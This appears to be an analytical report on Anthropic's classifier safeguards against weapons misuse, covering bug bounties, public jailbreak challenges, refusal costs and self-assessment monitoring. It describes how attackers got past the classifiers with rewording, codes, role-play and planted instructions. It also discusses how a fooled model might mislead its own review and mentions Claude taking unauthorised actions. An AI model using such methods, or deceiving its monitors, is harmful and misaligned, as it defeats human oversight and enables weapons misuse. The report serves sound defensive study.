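Participants sent in 113 reports, of which 85 were valid. None got passing answers to all ten questions, though nine got more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but only because of the programming error that let text through after the classifier flagged it.

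The usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of an estimate by Sharma and colleagues. Their central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based it on usage logs calibrated against the hours reported by 69 participants, who may have overstated how long they worked.

In the best reports, participants mostly exploited the scoring, either by rewording a question until it seemed innocent or by getting very long answers that happened to touch on many points in the rubric. The researchers read some of these answers and found them too general to help much with building a weapon, so the scores probably overstate how much dangerous help people got. No successful report included the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on unguarded models.

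Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the participants' messages against different defences. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and one with ordinary safety training to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%, so the output classifier stopped about three quarters of the harmful answers that got past the input classifier. The starting rates are low because participants had changed the questions so much that even an unrestricted model seldom gave a harmful answer.

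### The prototype and the later version

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which is too much for a commercial product. The bounty's result means little without this refusal rate, because a filter that blocks everything would also have no jailbreaks.

Anthropic then built a more practical version, which the bounty's participants never attacked:

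| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Rules cover | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Main test | People, for over 3,000 hours | Machine-generated attacks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% of attempts |
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
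| Extra computing | High, but no figure published | 23.7% |

The prototype withstood 3,000 hours of attack, but the 0.38% increase in refused conversations was measured on a later system, so it is wrong to report both figures as results for one system. The later system refused fewer conversations partly because its rules were narrower. When the researchers applied their improved methods to the prototype's wider set of rules, the false-positive rate on production traffic was about 1.74%.

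Anthropic tested the later version automatically with 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts, including many of the most effective known attacks and some aimed at classifiers. It excluded attacks that failed even on a model without safety training, since those would have made any defence look good. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. No single way of altering the text got answers to all ten target questions. All of the attacks were static, so the test did not cover attackers who adapt their prompts to the system's responses.

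An output classifier can also flag a reply only after the user has read the dangerous part. Sharma and colleagues checked for this by cutting off each blocked reply where the classifier would have stopped it. A language model judged the remaining text harmful in only 1.17% of attempts.

### The public challenge

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its classifiers and try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Over the following week, 339 participants worked for a total of roughly 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the participant count may leave out people who never passed it.

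Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days and shared $55,000. Anthropic judged only one of the four jailbreaks to be universal. Another was borderline, because its finder had to feed in parts of the last answer and alter the method considerably for some other questions. The other two entrants also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal.

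That definition matters more for judging a contest than it does to a criminal. Someone who uses several different tricks to get eight answers still has the answers, although it takes longer and the next question may need another trick. The definition captures whether the method can be passed on to someone less skilled.

The successful entrants used codes, role-play, harmless words in place of harmful ones, and planted instructions, all known kinds of attack. The automated grader made some mistakes, but Anthropic calculates that better grading would have changed only 0.26% of the outcomes. Anthropic also regraded the two people who had stopped one question short.

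Anthropic's 2026 summary of its research says that people found one universal jailbreak in "a bug bounty program" for the first classifiers. That description fits this public challenge, since participants in the invitation-only bounty found none.

### The 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and tested it alongside three newer ones, again with paid attackers. They counted an attack as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got passing answers to at least six of eight target questions. As before, a passing answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

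| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
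| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last row describes the system that Anthropic considers ready for production. People attacked it for an estimated 1,736 hours, and the single vulnerability took 30 hours to find. "No universal jailbreak" meant that no attack got passing answers to all eight questions, so the one vulnerability must have worked on six or seven. Six out of eight would meet FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak, though the two tests used different questions and scorers.

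The ranking of the designs is less certain than it looks in the table. If the final design were as weak as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation understates the uncertainty because it treats discoveries as random, when each person builds on earlier attempts. Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two designs by replacing half of the questions, giving participants sample questions with their rubrics, and raising the top reward to $35,000.

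There is better evidence that the exchange classifier fixed a real weakness in the older design. Four attacks got passing answers to all eight questions against the older design, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

In 569,000 attempts during the bounty on the third design, no participant found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this design, using automated tools and substantial effort. Elsewhere, researchers have defeated layered filters by getting past the layers one at a time.

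### The price in refusals and computing

Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points with the first practical version in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant. The 2026 version's refusal rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000 queries, comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic describes the change as an 87% drop in refusals. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the rebuilt older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Refusals fell by about a third from that level, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Anthropic also describes the final design's 0.05% as the refusal rate for harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, so it may include some justified refusals.

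Classifiers affect people asking about chemistry much more than averages over all traffic suggest. In 1,000 chemistry-related conversations between users and chatbots, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude refused 3.6% without classifiers and that the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The classifiers' false-positive rate was 1.5% on ordinary chemistry exam questions but 26% on a set of very hard ones. Larger classifiers did better on these questions, so the researchers attribute the errors more to limited understanding of chemistry than to the method itself. The 2026 probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, though Cunningham and colleagues don't say by how much.

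The fall in computation is much clearer. The first practical version added an estimated 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The 2026 system adds about 1% on traffic for the larger model Claude Opus 4. Using a probe as the first stage cut its computation to about an eighth of the third design's.

### Expert hours as a measure

Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts is an awkward measure because an attempt can be a careful plan or a stray message. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* instead gives the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak. In tests of biological misuse, they took 10 minutes to break one leading system using a weakness that was already public, and over seven hours to break another, released six months later, for which they had to invent a new attack. The institute estimates that the effort required rose about 40-fold,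 but it had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

The time needed to break a model also shows how uneven protection is. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that his team at the institute needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but about 10 minutes to break its safeguards on other harmful subjects. Among recent models from different companies, the time for the same kind of request ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the gains in protection mainly to companies' investment in defences such as separate classifiers. In data from a public competition, more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

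In 2026 the technology site The Decoder reported that the institute had needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. The earlier seven-hour test covered a different subject, so the two times don't show a decline.

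According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks. FAR.AI later tried 1,500 preset combinations on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak among them. OpenAI's fixes may explain part of the difference. The method may also explain part of it, because only the institute's experts could adapt their attacks to what they saw.

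Davies calls the number of hours needed to break a defence a "pretty rough metric". Each published time comes from one team, which grows more skilled and collects more tools every year. A defence that took seven hours to break in 2025 may therefore be stronger than one that took seven hours in 2023. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer. It also warns that a model may comply with a request and still give information that is wrong or that a novice couldn't use.

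Measuring expert hours also leaves out the work that machines do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's red team using its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused a request. According to the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, by February 2026 the team had an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, the expert's share of the time may shrink even if the attack needs a lot of computing. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating the attacker's cost in dollars.

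### What a bounty can show

When participants in a bounty find no universal jailbreak, the result is hard to interpret because it depends on how the organisers set up the trial.

The invited bounty paid a total of $95,000, or about $20 for each estimated hour of work. That may be enough for a hobbyist, but a leading specialist could earn more elsewhere. Participants also qualified for payment once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to seek more detail. Sharma and colleagues concede that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. For the later designs, Anthropic paid extra for more detailed answers and less for attacks that worked on only a few questions.

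The rules helped the attackers in some ways and limited them in others. Participants learned from a grader whether the model's answer was good, whereas a criminal would have to test a recipe in a laboratory to find out. In the public challenge, Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, which it would not do with a real product under attack. But the invited participants had passed a screening for ethics and experience, and had two months. A hostile government's specialists could take as long as they liked and would have no reason to report what they found.

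The choice of questions matters just as much. In the invited bounty, more than 30 reports got a passing answer to the easiest question and only four to the hardest. Since a universal jailbreak had to answer all ten, at most four reports could have qualified. If a real weapons project could do without the hardest answer, the test made the classifier look stronger than it was. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that an attacker would actually need answered.

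Sharma and colleagues also gave an illustrative estimate of how much partial success would help an attacker. Their example is a project with 50 steps, all of which must work. Each step has a 95% chance of working with full instructions and a 50% chance with half the detail. Based on a cautious reading of the best participant's results, they assumed that the attacker has a 60% chance of getting full instructions for each step and otherwise gets half the detail. The chance of completing the project then falls from about 8%, with full instructions throughout, to about two in a million. This is a good argument that a filter can still be useful even if it lets some information through. But in the calculation one failed step ends the project, while a real person could try again, ask a follow-up question or look in a textbook.

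The reported result of a public challenge can depend on when it ends. If Anthropic had closed its challenge after five days instead of seven, it would have announced that hundreds of people had failed to break the system, even though the classifiers would have been just as weak.

### Why people had to test a classifier

The automated test of early 2025 measured how well the classifiers handled variations on known techniques, but it could not measure how they would handle somebody who studied them to find a way round. No single alteration of the text worked on all ten questions in the test. Within days of Anthropic publishing that result, a team in the public challenge had a method that worked on all eight of the challenge's questions. The systems may not have been identical, but the contrast is the clearest reason not to rely on the automated figure alone.

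Further adversarial testing exposed weaknesses to scattered requests and disguised replies, which led to the exchange classifier. The bounty had also revealed the programming error. The classifier had flagged the text correctly, so testing it alone would not have caught the error. Cunningham and colleagues now recommend testing the product end to end. They also warn that teams relying only on synthetic tests can overfit their classifiers to those tests.

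Attacks from human red-teaming can be reused after the trial to compare classifiers cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues did this with about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, leaving out anyone whose attacks had gone into the training data. Their best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. Like other static tests, this one is limited because the attackers had been working against earlier systems and never faced the probe.

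Some participants in the invited bounty used language models to help develop their attacks, and the experts who broke the third design used automated tools, so the trials don't show that the attacker has to be human at every step. A classifier needs to be tested against an opponent that can change its attacks in response to what gets blocked. In early 2025 that opponent was usually a person, but the institute's automated technique suggests that software can now do at least part of the job.

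## What deployed classifiers catch and miss

Bounty participants know they are being tested and attack a handful of set questions. Records from live products cover what people do with a model across millions of conversations and every kind of harm, but they contain only the misuse that somebody detected. If a classifier misses a fraud and no victim, journalist or investigator traces it back to the model, the records look the same as if the fraud had never happened.

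### A model that reviews its own conversations

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes running several classifiers at once, each detecting specific types of harm. In June 2026 the company began using a broader method alongside them, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, and gives a one-sentence reason. The user never sees the instruction or Claude's response to it.

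Unlike the output classifiers described so far, self-assessment uses the main model as the judge, after the user has received the reply. It takes little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and its intermediate results are still in memory. Claude needs to process only the instruction and generate a few tokens, whereas a separate classifier has to process the whole conversation from the beginning. Self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation on production traffic, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an account of the study on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng).

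On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate. In a test of four model sizes, more capable models did much better. The smallest flagged about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, again with 1% false positives. The 96% and Fable 5's 78% were probably measured on different sets of conversations.

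Anthropic uses the assessments for monitoring, not to block replies. Every night, the system groups the flags by organisation, and Anthropic's safety team looks at accounts with several high-priority flags in one day. Grouping helps because most individual alarms are false when misuse is rare. Suppose a user has 20 harmless conversations in a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag. The chance of at least one flag is 18%, but the chance of three or more is about 0.1%.

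In practice, false flags aren't independent, since a toxicologist who asks about poisons all day may be wrongly flagged many times. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a business with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would collect about 100 false flags, so a raw count of flags would mostly pick out the largest customers. 凤凰网 describes a partial remedy for security researchers, in which an administrator adds a note to the hidden instruction naming the system that the researcher has permission to test. Claude then accepts work on that system but still flags attacks on anything else.

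### Harms that the specialised classifiers missed

Earlier evidence about gaps in harm taxonomies came mostly from benchmarks, for which researchers had deliberately written unusual rules. Self-assessment runs on Anthropic's live traffic alongside other safeguards, so any serious misuse that it alone finds reveals a gap that real users have already got through. Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and that they have used it to improve their other classifiers.

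凤凰网 describes some of the cases that self-assessment flagged. One customer using Claude through its API accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, the flags led to a group that was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate scams in which fraudsters win a victim's trust before taking their money. Self-assessment also flagged attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to train other models, and cases in which Claude had done something its user hadn't authorised.

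Only some of these expose a missing category. Child abuse is surely on Anthropic's list of harms, so if other tools missed those 100,000 violations, the taxonomy was probably not the reason. Claude's unauthorised actions are a better example of a missing category, because a classifier built to detect harmful requests is unlikely to flag a conversation in which the user did nothing wrong.

Anthropic also tested coverage by removing every example of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Claude still flagged these harms almost as often as before, and its flagging rate for fraud stayed between 80% and a little over 90%. The guard models with fixed categories did much worse on unfamiliar rules. However, Claude had presumably read a great deal about fraud and hacking before this training, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how well it would flag a kind of harm that nobody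 has yet described.

### What the 78% measures

The 78% is self-assessment's rate of agreement with a stronger classifier, not its recall. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them, with no false alarms. Self-assessment flags 78% of the 800, or 624. If it misses all 200 that the stronger classifier missed, its recall is 62%. If it catches all 200, its recall is 82%, but a comparison with the stronger classifier would count those 200 correct flags as false alarms.

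The true figure is probably closer to the lower end, because Claude and its teacher model, Claude Mythos Preview, are likely to share blind spots. Anthropic trained Claude for this task on assessments by Mythos Preview, which is more capable and had the full set of safety rules. In a second stage, it rewarded Claude for formatting its output correctly, identifying and classifying violations, noting refusals correctly, and giving a priority score close to the teacher's. The news site 凤凰网 lists inherited blind spots among the method's limitations. If the teacher doesn't detect some kind of misuse, Claude may not learn to detect it either, and agreement between the two can still be high.

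Estimating recall would require people to search the vast number of conversations that neither model flagged. Without that estimate, the detected cases that other methods had missed are still useful because they prove that the older safeguards had gaps, although they don't show how large the remaining gaps are.

### Whether a fooled model can judge itself

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the model doing the review is the one that has just been persuaded to help. A small moderation model may understand less, but the attacker's prompt hasn't already persuaded it. Suppose a reader convinces the library's chatbot that naming the murderer is harmless because the novel is out of print. If the chatbot is then asked whether it gave away a spoiler, it may well repeat the reader's argument.

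A model that answers a harmful question may still classify it as harmful when asked only to judge it, so asking the model again may help. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, a forum post about an evaluation of monitoring systems, reports that leading models lack "metacognitive coherence", meaning that what a model does can conflict with its own judgement of a request. The post also reports relatively good detection from a basic prompt.

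The 78% figure doesn't show whether the objection is right, because it presumably combines conversations in which Claude refused with those in which it helped. The objection concerns only the second group, and refused requests are likely to be easier to judge. Anthropic's test of live blocking is more relevant. Using self-assessment to block replies during the attack reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%.

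Anthropic's explanation is that a block shows attackers which message triggered it, so they can keep rewording that message until something gets through. That is a good reason to monitor silently. But the same result would follow from O'Shei's objection, since an attacker who can keep trying may find wording that fools Claude both when it answers and when it reviews the answer. Silent monitoring removes the attacker's feedback but doesn't make Claude harder to fool. If Claude gives a harmful answer and its review misses it, the attacker gets help without Anthropic being alerted.

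Zhang and colleagues treat self-assessment as an additional layer of defence, so the product may still be protected if a review is wrong. O'Shei likewise expects companies to keep independent controls that the model's own reasoning can't override. A model that had learned to mislead people in its replies could also lie in its assessments, as 凤凰网 notes.

### Two operations built from ordinary requests

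Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers included spies, extortionists and propagandists, and many gave Claude whole tasks instead of asking it isolated questions. One group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to test its malware against security products and alter it until the products no longer detected it.

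Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new and says they aren't typical, so they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of misuse is. They are also a poor test of the newest safeguards, because the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model was an illicit attempt to train another model on its output.

A single exchange may reveal little about a propaganda operation. In one operation, an account used Claude to produce articles for about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The prompts specified a format, an exact length and three or four links to other pages, as an honest publisher's might. But the operator also had Claude rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Someone who read the whole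 set could see that both sides were being manufactured, but any one slanted article could be ordinary opinion writing.

Anthropic's investigators connected the sites through evidence that would not appear in any conversation. The web addresses had been registered from France within ten weeks, and the sites shared hosting. The investigators traced the operation to a French advertising agency. Most of the articles they found had few real readers.

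The second operation reached a real audience. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to prepare daily material for a local radio station. Anthropic concluded that the work was part of a covert Russian state operation, but most of the content read like ordinary local journalism. The operator also told Claude to remove stylistic habits that might show the text was machine-written.

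Some of the operator's requests were more revealing. The operator asked for pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and used Claude in forging government documents. When Claude objected to scoring the station's staff on political loyalty, the operator gave the criterion a neutral name and continued. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. A better classifier might have caught parts of this from single exchanges, but Anthropic first identified the network after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an outside group that investigates Russian influence. Anthropic then built automated detection based on the operators' behaviour.

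Anthropic has ways to look for patterns across conversations. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, which can reveal a pattern across interactions that look harmless individually. The nightly grouping of self-assessment flags has a similar purpose, but it can only group conversations that raised a flag.

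Grouping by customer also fails when attackers use somebody else's account. One French-speaking hacker spent a month attacking European political organisations using only stolen API keys, the codes that identify paying customers to Anthropic's systems. The hacker's software switched between keys so that the attacks blended in with the owners' legitimate traffic. The hacker broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on their list.

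### Eleven months without the classifiers

A classifier also misses every attack in conversations where it isn't running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had not covered conversations on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

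The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the people who normally review flagged exchanges received nothing. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many of them could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate prepared answers. Anthropic says that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the firms, for example as a red-teamer.

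This was a deployment failure, so it is not evidence about the classifiers' accuracy. Even classifiers with perfect recall in every test would have blocked nothing on these platforms. In the earlier invented example, the classifier blocked 67% of all harm. If a tenth of the harmful requests came through a route without classifiers, that figure would fall to 60%, and improving the classifier would not block any of that tenth. Sending a single test message known to trigger the classifier through the contractors' platform would have revealed the problem.

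Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62. However, the review relied on another classifier to check what people had asked, and Karne's experiment with softly worded requests suggests that such a search could miss some misuse.

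Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for chemical and biological weapons of known types once the gap came to light, but kept it within "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. Outsiders can do little to check this, since Anthropic both ran the review and decided what to publish. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same disclosures, praises the company for revealing alarming facts that it could have kept to itself, though this praise depends on the presumption that Anthropic hasn't silently left out the worst.
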